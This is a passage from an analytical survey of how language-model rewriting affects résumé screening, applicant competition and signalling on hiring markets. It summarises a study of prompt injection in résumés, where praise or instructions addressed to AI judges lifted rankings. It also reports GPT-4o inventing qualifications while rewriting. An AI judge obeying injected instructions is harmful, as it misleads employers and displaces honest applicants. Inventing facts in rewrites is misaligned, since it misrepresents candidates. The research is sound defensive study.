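A second rewrite by the same model raised scores only slightly. This fits the assumption that a rewrite replaces the style, because scores would keep rising if each rewrite improved on the previous one. It also suggests that an employer's rewrite will raise scores more for applicants who haven't used a model than for those who have.

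### The advantage of a better model

Cohen and colleagues compare language models by stochastic dominance. Model *A* dominates model *B* if, for every résumé *x* and every function *v* that never falls when a feature improves,

E[*v*(*A*(*x*))] ≥ E[*v*(*B*(*x*))]

An accept-or-reject rule that outputs 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection is one such function, as long as better features never hurt an applicant. Its expected value is the chance of acceptance. So if the privileged group's model dominates the other group's, a privileged applicant has at least as high a chance of acceptance as an unprivileged applicant with the same résumé. Qualified applicants from the privileged group therefore have, on average, at least as high a chance as qualified applicants from the other group.

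Under the theorem, the advantage can be zero. A better model doesn't help someone whose original résumé already passes, or someone whose facts are too weak to pass however they are worded. A better model can also do worse in a particular case.

Dominance is hard to satisfy, because *A* must do at least as well as *B* under every scoring rule that rewards better features. Real models may not be ordered this way. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's letters scored higher than those of its successor, GPT-5-mini, only when the judges didn't see the CV.

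The number of drafts can matter as much as the model. Suppose a rewrite passes 60% of the time with the better model and 20% of the time with the weaker one. An applicant who writes four independent drafts with the weaker model and can identify the best has a 59% chance of passing. The theory is limited to one draft per applicant, so it leaves out the advantage of writing more drafts and having a good way to test them.

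### The two-ticket scheme

The employer first commits to a scoring rule, a threshold and its own language model. It then uses the model to rewrite every submission, scores both the original and the rewrite, and accepts the applicant if either passes. Each applicant has two chances, or tickets.

Take an applicant whose original résumé would fail. Let *p* be the chance that a rewrite by the privileged group's model passes, *u* the chance for the unprivileged group's model, and *h* the chance for the employer's. The employer rejects the applicant only if both versions fail, which for a privileged applicant has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*). The gap between the groups is therefore

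(1 − *h*)(*p* − *u*)

Without the scheme, the gap would be *p* − *u*. The employer's rewrite reduces the gap because it helps only applicants whose own version failed, and more of those are unprivileged. If *h* is one half, the gap halves.

Cohen and colleagues use this formula to prove that the scheme does not widen the gap for any résumé if the privileged group's model dominates the other group's and the threshold stays the same. Qualified applicants in both groups also become at least as likely to get in.

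The accuracy guarantee also assumes that the employer accepts as many qualified applicants as it can without accepting any unqualified ones. The employer must then set the threshold at the highest score that any unqualified applicant could reach, even with a very lucky rewrite. If the threshold can stay there when the scheme begins, the extra chances at a high score admit only qualified people, so accuracy can't fall.

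The threshold can stay where it was if the privileged group's model dominates the employer's. Some unqualified applicants could already use the better model, so the employer's rewrites don't raise the highest score an unqualified applicant can get. If the employer's model were stronger, its rewrites might raise that score. Dominance is sufficient for keeping the threshold the same, but not necessary.

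### More than two tickets

The employer can repeat the process by rewriting the better version again and keeping the highest score so far. After *n* employer rewrites, the gap for a given résumé is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ(*p* − *u*)

The table uses a qualified applicant whose original résumé fails, with *p* at 60%, *u* at 20% and *h* at 50%.

| Versions scored | Chance with the better model | Chance with the weaker model | Gap in percentage points |
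|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (submission only) | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 6 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 1.3 |
| 11 | 99.96% | 99.92% | 0.04 |

An applicant with no model would have a 50% chance of passing with two versions and 75% with three. As the number of rewrites grows, the outcome comes to depend only on the facts and the employer's model, and applicants eventually get in unless they have no chance of passing. The scheme thus approaches the rule that gives each submission the best score it can reach, and finds that score by repeated sampling.

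Scoring two tickets, the submitted application and one employer rewrite, isn't enough to make the rule manipulation-proof. In the example, an applicant with the better model has an 80% chance of being accepted if they use it and a 50% chance if they don't. With ten employer rewrites, using the model raises that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The gap can close slowly for applicants with a small chance. If *h* is 1%, halving the gap takes 69 rewrites. At the prices that Cohen and colleagues list for GPT-4o, rewriting a thousand-token résumé costs less than a cent, so 69 rewrites would still be affordable. But the formula treats each rewrite as an independent draw, and in their tests a strong model changed a résumé much less the second time. If later versions mostly repeat earlier ones, they help less than the table suggests.

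The convergence theorem also assumes that the employer's model dominates the privileged group's, which is the reverse of the condition that keeps the threshold fixed. Both conditions can hold only if the two models are equally good. However, the proof works under a weaker assumption, because the chance of rejection shrinks towards zero whenever *h* is above zero, whatever model the applicant used. The employer's model can therefore be somewhat weaker than the privileged group's, as long as it has some chance of success wherever the applicants' models do.

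An employer could equalize applicants' chances at once by ignoring the submitted wording and scoring only its own rewrite. Under the model's assumptions, both applicants in the table would then have a 50% chance, which is 10 percentage points lower than before for the applicant with the better model and 30 points higher for the other. The employer could reduce the role of luck by averaging the scores of several rewrites. Cohen and colleagues keep the submitted version because a rewrite sometimes lowers a score, and they don't want the employer's model to harm anyone.

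### Results on 520 résumés

Cohen and colleagues tested the two-ticket scheme on technology résumés from a public recruitment dataset, half from project managers and half from designers. They put half the applicants in the privileged group, which used GPT-4o, the employer's model. The others had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or nothing. Resume Matcher scored everyone against the DoorDash and Google advertisements, and each applicant submitted the higher-scoring version. The table gives the share of qualified applicants who passed and the gap between the groups in percentage points.

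| Job | Unprivileged group's model | Passed, one ticket | Passed, two tickets | Gap, one ticket | Gap, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | none | 11% | 14% | 10 | 5 |
| Product manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 | 8 |
| Product manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 4 | 3 |
| Designer | none | 22% | 38% | 27 | 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 | 8 |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 36% | 0 | 1 |

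The scheme helped most when the unprivileged group had no model, and it nearly closed the gap for designers. For three of the designer gaps, though, the preprint doesn't make clear which group was ahead. For the management job, the figures imply that the share of qualified unprivileged applicants who passed roughly doubled, from about 6% to 11–12%, while the privileged group's share stayed near 16%. With GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offered for free, there was little inequality to correct.

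Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Under the scheme, it was still only 55% to 56% for the management job and 65% to 69% for the design job. Half of the résumés were unqualified, so rejecting everyone would have been about 50% accurate.

The scorer and the labels explain some of this weakness. The researchers counted project managers as qualified for the DoorDash job, but DoorDash wanted product managers, a different occupation, with at least five years' experience in that role. Resume Matcher also scores applicants by matching words, which is a crude way to judge people. Sood built RecruitBench, a set of 1,594 résumé–job pairs from recruiters with records of how far the candidates progressed. Older word-based methods did little better than chance on it, while systems based on language models did much better. An AI judge might respond to rewriting differently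 from Resume Matcher, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to what an employer with an AI judge would gain.

The small differences deserve little weight. Cohen and colleagues report narrow margins of error from 500 train-test splits of the data, but each group contained the same people throughout. Each group had only about 130 qualified applicants for each job, so a change of one percentage point is about one person.

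### When the guarantees fail

Accepting no unqualified applicants is an unusual aim, and it means rejecting many qualified ones. Even when the employer in the test scored two versions of each résumé, it rejected 86% or more of the qualified applicants for the management job. An employer that tolerates some mistakes can set a lower threshold, but then extra versions help unqualified applicants too. Suppose each version of an unqualified applicant's résumé has an independent 5% chance of passing. The applicant gets in about 10% of the time with two versions, 40% with ten, and 99% with ninety. The gap between the groups still shrinks, but partly because the employer accepts more unqualified applicants from both. An AI judge that gives varying scores to the same text adds to the problem, because each extra version also gives the applicant another chance at a lucky score.

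The threshold didn't stay fixed in practice either. When Cohen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the résumés for the management job, the threshold rose from 84.3 to 86.1. That rise is three-quarters of the 2.4 points that GPT-4o added to the project manager's résumé. In a finite group of applicants, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring unqualified résumé. If that applicant hasn't already used a model, the employer's rewrite may raise the résumé's score, and the threshold with it. The threshold rose only about half a point when the researchers also varied who belonged to which group.

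If an applicant invents a job, the employer's rewrite preserves it along with the real ones, because the model treats every stated fact as fundamental. To keep out every unqualified applicant, the employer would have to set the threshold above the best score a liar could reach, so the scheme still needs separate checks on facts.

The language model may also invent qualifications. When Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to tailor a game artist's résumé to a project-management job, it described the artist as a "project manager with over 5 years of experience". It also copied the advertisement's requirement for upper-intermediate English into the artist's list of languages. For the main experiments, they used a general request to improve the résumé and included the warning "I will be punished if I lie about my qualifications". They found less invention in a random sample of the results.

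The rewrites still contain some invention, though less. In GPT-4o's version of the project manager's résumé, a course in project management became a "Certification". The original gave only a title, an employer and a starting date for the current job, and GPT-4o added duties, apparently from the applicant's general list of skills. These changes are small, but they alter facts that the theory treats as fixed. They are also worse coming from the employer than from the applicant, because the employer may then accept someone because of a claim the applicant never made. Comparing the facts in each rewrite with those in the submission would catch some of these errors.

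The employer must also choose a model without knowing which ones applicants use. Cohen and colleagues recommend the strongest model that is still weaker than the applicants' best. In the 0-to-100 example where half of the applicants raise their own scores by 10 points, an employer's model that adds only 5 leaves a 5-point difference between the groups, and the employer misjudges 2.5% of applicants. A model that adds 20 points to every original does no harm if the employer raises the threshold to 80. So, at least when the gains are uniform, staying below the applicants' best model matters more for the proof, which keeps the threshold fixed, than for accuracy.

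Judges favour different writer models, so the best model for rewriting depends on the judge. Pagan and colleagues tested nine judges. When the judges saw both the CV and the letter, DeepSeek V3.2 had the strongest preferences among writer models and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest. An employer could run past applications through several rewriting models and keep the one whose versions its own judge scores highest. Applicants would then gain less from guessing what the judge favours, because every application would be rewritten to suit that judge. But the highest-scoring model might exaggerate, so the employer would also have to check the rewrites against the facts in the originals.

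## Competition among applicants for limited places

The two-ticket scheme accepts everyone whose résumé passes the threshold. An employer with too few places for all of them ranks the applicants and accepts from the top until the places are filled, so one applicant can gain a place only if another loses it. The value of gaming then depends on how many other applicants are doing it, which a model with a single applicant leaves out.

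### Two applicants and one place

Suppose two equally good applicants compete for a job worth 1 to each. Gaming lowers an applicant's payoff by *c* but puts them ahead of a rival who hasn't gamed. If both game, or neither does, each has an even chance of getting the job. The table shows one applicant's average payoff.

| | Rival doesn't game | Rival games |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant doesn't game | 0.5 | 0 |
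| Applicant games | 1 − *c* | 0.5 − *c* |

Gaming raises an applicant's expected payoff by 0.5 − *c* whatever the rival does, so both applicants game if *c* is below 0.5. Their chances are then even again, but each is worse off by *c* than if neither had gamed, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A language model can bring *c* close to zero, which makes that loss small, but an applicant who doesn't game still loses the job to a rival who does.

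The game changes if one applicant is better. Suppose the stronger one starts with a score of 70 and the weaker one with 60, and gaming adds 20 points to either score. The weaker applicant wins only by gaming when the stronger one doesn't, because the stronger one wins 90 to 80 if both do. The stronger applicant therefore needs to game only when the weaker one does. In equilibrium the stronger applicant games with probability 1 − *c* and the weaker one with probability *c*, so the weaker one gets the job with probability *c*². That is 16% if *c* is 0.4 and 1% if *c* is 0.1. The employer benefits here when gaming is easier (a lower *c*), because the stronger applicant then nearly always games in self-defence.

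When applicants differ in their ability to game the judge, a weaker applicant can beat a stronger one. If both use a model, and it raises the weaker application's score from 60 to 80 but the stronger one's only from 70 to 75, the weaker applicant wins.

### When competition preserves the order

Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, study a school that admits a fixed share of a large population by rank. They prove that, in equilibrium, each applicant has the same chance of admission as their original rank would have given them. This is because a more skilled applicant needs less effort to reach any given score, so a score that is worth the effort for one applicant is also worth it for everyone who started with a higher rank.

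In the 0-to-100 example, applicants will raise their scores by at most 20 points, and there are places for 40% of them. Those who started just below 60 won't go beyond 80, so those who started above 60 can secure a place by scoring 80. Competition therefore raises the cut-off to 80, and accuracy is 100%. Hardt and colleagues' scorer had to know how hard it is to gain a point in order to choose that threshold, but an employer that ranks applicants doesn't need to know this.

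The maximum score of 100 still causes errors. If every applicant can add 50 points without effort or expense, half of them tie at 100, but there are places for only 40% of all applicants. Choosing at random among those tied gives an accuracy of 84%.

The theorem also assumes that everyone finds it equally easy to turn effort into a higher score. In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager (2022) call this a very strong assumption because richer students can pay for tutoring. Liu and colleagues relax it by adding a group whose surroundings make effort more productive. Some members of that group then take places from more skilled applicants in the other group.

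The same thing happens if only some applicants use a language model. The next table assumes that a free rewrite adds 20 points for anyone who uses it.

| Share who use it | Cut-off | Users accepted | Non-users accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60% (a lone user) | 40% | 100% |
| 25% | 65 | 55% | 35% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 70 | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| 75% | 75 | 45% | 25% | 92.5% |
| 100% | 80 | 40% | 20% (a lone non-user) | 100% |

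As more applicants use the rewrite, users' chance of getting a place falls back toward the 40% they had when nobody used it. But a user's chance is always 20 percentage points higher than a non-user's, so the incentive to use the rewrite never weakens. Accuracy is lowest when half of the applicants use it.

### Responding to last year's cut-off

Applicants can't know this year's cut-off when they write their applications, so Sahoo and Wager assume that applicants respond to last year's. In their model, the employer uses the same scoring weights and accepts the same share of applicants every year, so the cut-off changes as the applications change.

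Without randomness in the scores, the cut-off may never settle. An applicant raises a score to exactly last year's cut-off if that is worth the effort, but makes no effort if the cut-off is even slightly too high. Noise smooths out these jumps because no score then guarantees a place. Sahoo and Wager prove that there is a single equilibrium cut-off if the variance of the noise is above a certain level, and that the cut-off converges to it over the years if the variance is above twice that level.

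An AI judge's scores vary, which adds some noise, but the variance required for the guarantee doubles each time the effort of making changes halves. The guarantee therefore can't be met when rewriting takes almost no effort. But if rewriting takes no effort and the gain from it is limited, applicants' letters don't depend on the cut-off, so the cut-off settles at once, as retraining does in that case.

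### Ten résumés for one job

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested this kind of competition on two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each judge ranked ten invented résumés for an IT support job. The researchers added a short sentence to some of the résumés. It contained no new qualification, but either praised the candidate or told the judge what to decide.

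In the equal pools, every candidate had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. The mixed pools had five candidates with five years and five with ten. The table compares each pool when a single résumé contained the sentence with the same pool without it. Each cell gives the average number of places that résumé gained, then how often it moved up.

| Candidate | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
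|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | praise | 4.2 places, 86% | 0.6 places, 7% |
| Equal pool | instruction | 4.1 places, 85% | 2.4 places, 60% |
| Mixed pool, 10 years | praise | 1.5 places, 59% | 0.1 places, 14% |
| Mixed pool, 10 years | instruction | 2.0 places, 79% | 1.0 places, 49% |
| Mixed pool, 5 years | praise | 3.0 places, 41% | 0.0 places, 7% |
| Mixed pool, 5 years | instruction | 6.5 places, 93% | 2.6 places, 46% |

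In an equal pool, the average starting rank is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. Either sentence produced nearly that gain with DeepSeek. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's rankings, but the gain of 0.6 places is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 7%, because almost every success would have to be a jump from last place to first.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that less experienced candidates can occasionally outrank more experienced ones, which understates the result for DeepSeek and the instruction. The five less experienced candidates' average starting rank was at worst 8, so a gain of 6.5 places left them at about 1.5 on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience.

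These figures come from a simplified contest. The résumés shared one template, and years of experience were the only measure of quality. Every candidate also met the job's minimum, so an employer might not much mind choosing one with five years of experience. Both judges are well behind the current leading models, and real applicants could tailor their text to each job.

### What happens as the sentence spreads

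Baxi and colleagues then added the sentence to more of the résumés. In the equal pool, the average gain with DeepSeek fell steadily, and the share of marked résumés that moved up approached zero once about 80% contained the sentence. The gain declined in the same way with GPT-4o-mini when the sentence was an instruction, while praise had little effect on that model at any level.

Part of this decline is arithmetic, because the ten ranks always add up to 55 and the average gain must be zero when all ten résumés contain the sentence. But when eight of the ten contained it, a judge that always put those résumés first would still have moved two-thirds of them up. The actual success rate was much lower, which suggests that DeepSeek largely stopped responding to the sentence once it was common.

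When most résumés are marked, a small average gain among them can mean a large loss for the few that aren't. If nine marked résumés gain a third of a place each, the tenth loses three places. Baxi and colleagues didn't report what happened to the unmarked résumés. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting web pages cited by AI search engines, recommends testing several levels of adoption, from none to all, and measuring the effect on both adopters and non-adopters.

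In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline when up to ten web documents competed for a high position in a model's answer. The most effective edit put a summary at the top of the document. For shop products, it moved a document up 0.36 places on average when no other document used it, and the gain fell towards zero as the others adopted it. Even when no other document used the same edit, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject brought a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Putting a product first in the model's input moved it up 2.77 places, so an employer that asks a judge to rank a batch of résumés should shuffle them, as Baxi and colleagues did.

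### Costs that applicants impose on each other

One applicant's gaming can also affect others when places are unlimited. If many students falsely say they were top of their class, a university may start to check. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, add this effect to the standard model. An externality is a cost that one person's action imposes on others. Each applicant's payoff becomes

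value of the score − cost of own changes − externality from others

The researchers prove that the applicants' game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and that a computer can find it efficiently, under three conditions. The cost of a change must grow with the square of its size, any two applicants must impose equal externalities on each other, and the total externality must be smooth and convex (never curving downwards). The proof combines all the payoffs into a single function that rises whenever an applicant benefits from changing. This function has only one peak, which is the equilibrium.

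In one of their examples, an applicant's risk of an audit depends on how much they and the other applicants have changed. Suppose two applicants start at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each gets 2*d* − *d*² from raising a feature by *d*. Alone, each would raise it to 1. If each also faces an audit penalty of 0.9 times the square of their own change times the square of the other's, both stop at about 0.70. An applicant who changes nothing faces no penalty. In a second example, applicants, including honest ones, are worse off when their submissions look alike.

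The model describes shared risks well but not a fixed number of places. In it, other applicants can make gaming more burdensome, but a given score is worth the same however many people reach it.

### Copying applicants who got in

Applicants who can't see the scoring rule can still look at who was accepted. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, model applicants who each see some accepted people similar to themselves and change their features to resemble one of them. If they see nobody suitable, they change nothing. Imitation makes sense when the scorer treats similar people alike, but it makes an applicant's response depend on who was accepted as well as on the rule.

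In one study's simulations, classifiers designed for applicants who act independently typically lost 2% to 4% of their accuracy when applicants imitated each other, and about 1% to 2% when only half did. Imitation also got more initially rejected applicants accepted than independent gaming did. One reason may be that the simulated imitators copy a visible peer even if the burden of changing outweighs the benefit of acceptance. The study used linear classifiers and numerical data, so it shows little about copied letters.

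There is better evidence that writers imitate winners. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes ranking competitions in which less successful authors, both human and AI, copied the top documents, and the documents became more alike. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) reports that authors borrowed somewhat less from earlier winners when they used AI tools. It also shows that an equilibrium may not exist when one document competes in several rankings, as a CV does when an applicant sends it to many employers.

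### Does saturation protect the employer?

If every applicant games the judge, none of them is better off than if no one had. The employer benefits only if the changes leave the candidates in the right order. That order should be easiest to keep when every résumé gets the same added sentence, but this is untested for unequal candidates. In pools of ten résumés with mixed experience levels, Baxi and colleagues added the sentence to only one level at a time, never to all ten résumés.

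Rewriting changes applications less uniformly than adding a sentence does. Chen and Xiao came close to testing full adoption when they gave both candidates in a pair the same kind of rewrite. This often changed the candidates' order, though sometimes only by breaking a tie or correcting a mistake. In the tests behind the two-ticket scheme, a rewrite by the same model preserved much, but not all, of the original order.

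Applicants also use different models. If everyone in the 0-to-100 example rewrites but half gain 10 points more than the rest, the employer still misjudges 5% of applicants, the same share as when only half had a model that added 10 points.

Saturation is also some way off. Zhang and colleagues found very few real résumés with hidden instructions. If Baxi and colleagues' results carry over, an instruction that escapes detection helps an applicant most at this stage. Ordinary help from AI is much more common. Nearly half of the graduating seniors in NACE's 2026 survey had used AI in their job search, though not always to write, and accuracy in the adoption example was lowest when the adoption rate was one half.

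## What a written application still signals

As more applicants rewrite their letters, employers can change what they conclude from a good one. Signalling theory studies these conclusions. The economist Michael Spence founded it in 1973 by asking why employers might value a qualification that doesn't make anyone better at the job. He answered that it can still identify able people if they find it easier to earn than others do.

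In Hardt and colleagues' game, the employer commits to a published rule, whereas Spence's employer sees each application and then estimates the sender's ability as well as it can. In equilibrium, those estimates are right on average, given what each kind of applicant sends, and no applicant would gain by sending something else. This equilibrium is closer to a stable point than to a commitment solution. Spence's theory also works when there is no original draft to recover, because a letter can be informative if only some kinds of applicant find it worth sending.

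An equilibrium is separating if strong and weak applicants send different signals, which lets the employer tell them apart. It is pooling if they all send the same signal. In partial pooling, only some weak applicants copy the strong ones.

### Why cheapness alone doesn't destroy a signal

Suppose an applicant gains 1 from being recognised as strong rather than weak. Each unit of polish on a letter takes effort worth 1.0 to a weak applicant and 0.4 to a strong one, perhaps because the strong one understands the job better. If the employer takes one unit of polish as proof of strength, a weak applicant has no reason to add it, because the effort would cancel out the gain. A strong applicant who adds it is better off by 0.6. The employer can therefore tell strong applicants from weak ones by their letters, even though the polish itself is of no use to the employer.

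Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a unit to 0.1 for weak applicants and 0.08 for strong ones. One unit no longer distinguishes them, but ten units do, because they would still cost a weak applicant 1.0. The letter is as informative as before, but the strong applicant's cost has doubled to 0.8.

If AI had instead cut the effort per unit of polish to a tenth for both applicants, the strong applicant would spend 0.04 on each of the ten units, or 0.4 in total, as before. With no limit on polish, the total effort the strong applicant needs to stand apart is their effort per unit divided by the weak applicant's. AI damages the signal by bringing the two applicants' effort per unit closer together. If they become equal, the signal fails, because any level of polish worth reaching for one applicant is worth reaching for everyone.

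Polish also fails as a signal if everyone can reach the maximum with little effort, which is a realistic concern for a one-page letter. Suppose 40% of applicants are strong and nobody can add more than three units of polish. Adding all three takes 0.3 units of effort for a weak applicant and 0.24 for a strong one. If everyone does so, the employer can't tell applicants apart and can only estimate that each has a 40% chance of being strong. That estimate is worth 0.4 to an applicant, which is more than the effort of polishing, and anyone who sends a plainer letter looks weak, so everyone adds all three units.

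With a ceiling of five units, polishing reduces a weak applicant's payoff by 0.5, which is more than a polished letter is worth if all the other weak applicants polish too. The result is partial pooling, in which two-thirds of the weak applicants polish, so half of the polished letters come from strong applicants. A polished letter is therefore worth 0.5, and the weak applicants who send one break even.

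| Unit cost, weak | Unit cost, strong | Most polish possible | Outcome | Strong applicant pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | no limit | separating at 1 unit | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | no limit | separating at 10 units | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | no limit | separating at 10 units | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 5 units | partial pooling at 5 units | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 3 units | pooling at 3 units | 0.24 |
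| 0.1 | 0.1 | no limit | pooling on plain letters | 0 |

Signalling games usually have several equilibria. The table shows the ones that pass a standard test based on which kind of applicant would have more reason to send an unexpected letter.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, analyses a fuller version of this problem, in which applicants choose whether to pay for AI and employers can't see who did. AI saves weak applicants more effort, so they start using it for less demanding letters than strong applicants do. Over some range of letter quality, a weak applicant with AI can improve a letter with less effort than a strong applicant who still writes without it. A slightly better letter is then weak evidence of ability, and a strong applicant may need a much better one to stand out.

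Strictly, cheap talk is a message that can be sent without effort or expense, whether or not it is true. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) applies the term to cover letters, because work that once took a few hours now takes seconds or minutes. Letters do take less work now, but whether employers can still learn from them depends on two empirical questions: whom AI helps most, and how much room remains for a strong applicant to do better.

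### What changed on Freelancer

The best field evidence comes from two studies of Freelancer, an online marketplace for contract work. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert examined about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored workers' letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the specific job. The platform's click records showed how long after opening the advertisement each worker applied.

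Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of winning the job as much as cutting the asking price by $25.67. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the equivalent cut was $14.85. Letters also stopped predicting good work. In the earlier period, each extra point on the scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the association was almost exactly zero, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out the earlier value. Both rating estimates cover only workers who were hired, not applicants in general.

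Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the advertisement and writing the letter. Even this small effort made letters informative, because workers who took longer wrote more specific letters and did better work. After ChatGPT, time spent predicted whether a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating almost as strongly as before. But letters showed less reliably how long a worker had spent, so employers lost one way of recognising careful workers. Among letters from the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

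Those results are all measurements, but Galdin and Silbert's most striking figures come from a simulation. They fitted a signalling model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed letters from the model and left everything else the same. In the simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because more able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers relied more on price.

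The simulation is more extreme than what the researchers observed, because employers in 2024 still valued letters more than half as much as before. It is also biased towards letters, because the model infers ability from the prices workers asked and the effort they put into applying, and so misses ability that shows up only elsewhere, such as in a portfolio. The finding that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of differences in ability depends on measuring ability this way.

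In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye looked more closely at the months around April 2023, when Freelancer released its AI letter writer to workers on the more expensive membership plans. They used 5.8 million applications for programming and internet-marketing jobs, and measured tailoring by how well a letter's keywords matched the advertisement. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained less than half as much from access to it as the average worker did. In terms of the polish example, AI narrowed the gap between the effort strong and weak writers need to produce a good letter.

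The association between tailoring and callbacks (the employer opening a private chat with the worker) then fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers also seem to have become more sceptical of tailored letters in general, so a worker who wrote a careful letter by hand got less credit for it. The fall began in the first month and was larger among employers who had already hired on the platform (51%) than among newcomers (29%).

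Employers relied more on work histories. The association between a worker's reputation score and callbacks rose by 22%, although reputation's association with job offers barely changed. Cui, Dias and Ye found no clear change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed. This doesn't contradict the simulation, because the same number of jobs can go to different people. The data also cover only about five months after the release, on a platform where past reviews are unusually easy to see.

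How applicants edit an AI draft may still carry some information. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the letters written with the tool to the employer within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given an average of 0.44%. People probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them, so this doesn't prove that editing works. But if they do, employers can still learn something about fit from an edited letter.

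### Experiments with applicants and recruiters

The Freelancer studies can't show what a given applicant would have written without AI. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo, Wicker and Zaccaria had 137 students at two Dutch universities spend about an hour writing a cover letter to one of four large companies, such as Philips or PwC. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each letter without knowing who had used it.

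ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The gain was largest among the weakest letters. For introductions, it was 0.43 standard deviations near the bottom of the grade range and 0.08 near the top. These figures compare the distribution of grades in the two groups and don't track individual writers, but they are consistent with the Freelancer finding that less skilled writers gained most.

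The better letters didn't detectably increase the recruiters' willingness to interview. ChatGPT mainly improved openings and closings, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. Students asked for help with the motivation section as often as with anything else, but it didn't improve significantly. A plausible explanation is that ChatGPT had no information about why each student wanted the job. However, the experiment used GPT-3.5 and was too small to exclude a moderate effect on interviews.

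In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read a selection of the letters. Those asked to identify the ones written with ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Recruiters who were told which letters had involved ChatGPT rated the best unaided letters higher than those told only that some had. The researchers describe this as a reward for writing without AI. But recruiters told nothing about AI rated those letters almost as highly, so knowing which letters were unaided may only have removed a penalty caused by suspicion. The comparison also rests on just two high-quality unaided letters.

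*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* adds a direct measure of the writers' expertise. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright had 343 people write pitches both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none, first without ChatGPT and then with it. A group of 801 evaluators, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated the chance that each writer was an expert. Their average estimate was 45% with or without ChatGPT, but they were less able to tell experts from non-experts when the writers had used it, which is consistent with a move towards pooling.

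The pitches were a poor guide to expertise even without ChatGPT, which raised evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. On a scale where a perfect judgement scores 0 and a confident mistake scores almost 1, the average squared error without ChatGPT was 0.30. Half the writers were experts, so an evaluator who always answered "50%" would have scored 0.25. Evaluators did rate experts slightly higher, but they drew overly strong conclusions from weak evidence. The 9% estimate comes from a logarithmic version of the same measure, and ChatGPT's effect on the plain squared error was too small to distinguish from zero.

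### What can replace the letter

When writers could use ChatGPT, evaluators in that experiment were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for other evidence, such as a background check. In a follow-up survey about hiring, they most often preferred interviews. According to the theory, evaluators should look for evidence that strong applicants can produce much more easily than weak ones, even when both have AI.

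Vaccari calls this a hard signal and gives the example of a supervised work trial. In the polish example with AI, suppose a short trial takes effort worth 0.6 to a weak applicant who wants to pass as strong, and 0.12 to a strong one. The letter then only has to make up the remaining 0.4 needed to deter weak applicants, which takes four units of polish instead of ten. The strong applicant's effort is 0.12 for the trial and 0.32 for the letter, or 0.44 in total, compared with 0.8 for the letter alone. If polish can't exceed three units, the letter alone no longer separates strong applicants from weak ones, but it still can when combined with a trial that takes effort worth at least 0.7 to a weak applicant.

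This assumes that AI can't do the trial. Employers often set unsupervised take-home assignments instead. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) groups these with cover letters as reports that applicants can inflate. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, screening becomes harder the more applicants vary in their ability to game it. But using reports can still be better than relying only on the qualifications an employer can observe directly.

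Interviews by an AI system are a newer option. Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Better Together*, ran two experiments in which recruiters chose candidates for a final interview with a human. Candidates shortlisted with the help of AI interviews passed that final interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone, by 17.5 percentage points on one estimate and 20 on the other. Only the 17.5-point estimate is statistically significant, and only barely. The AI interview helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information.

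Three-quarters of the candidates invited to the AI interview never completed it. Aka and Palikot found that completing it reflected how actively people were looking for work more than how well they were likely to do. The interview may therefore have taken over the cover letter's old function of showing that an applicant wanted the job enough to spend time on the application. It will keep that function only while applicants have to attend in person, or at least answer for themselves, because someone alone at a computer can read out answers written by a language model.

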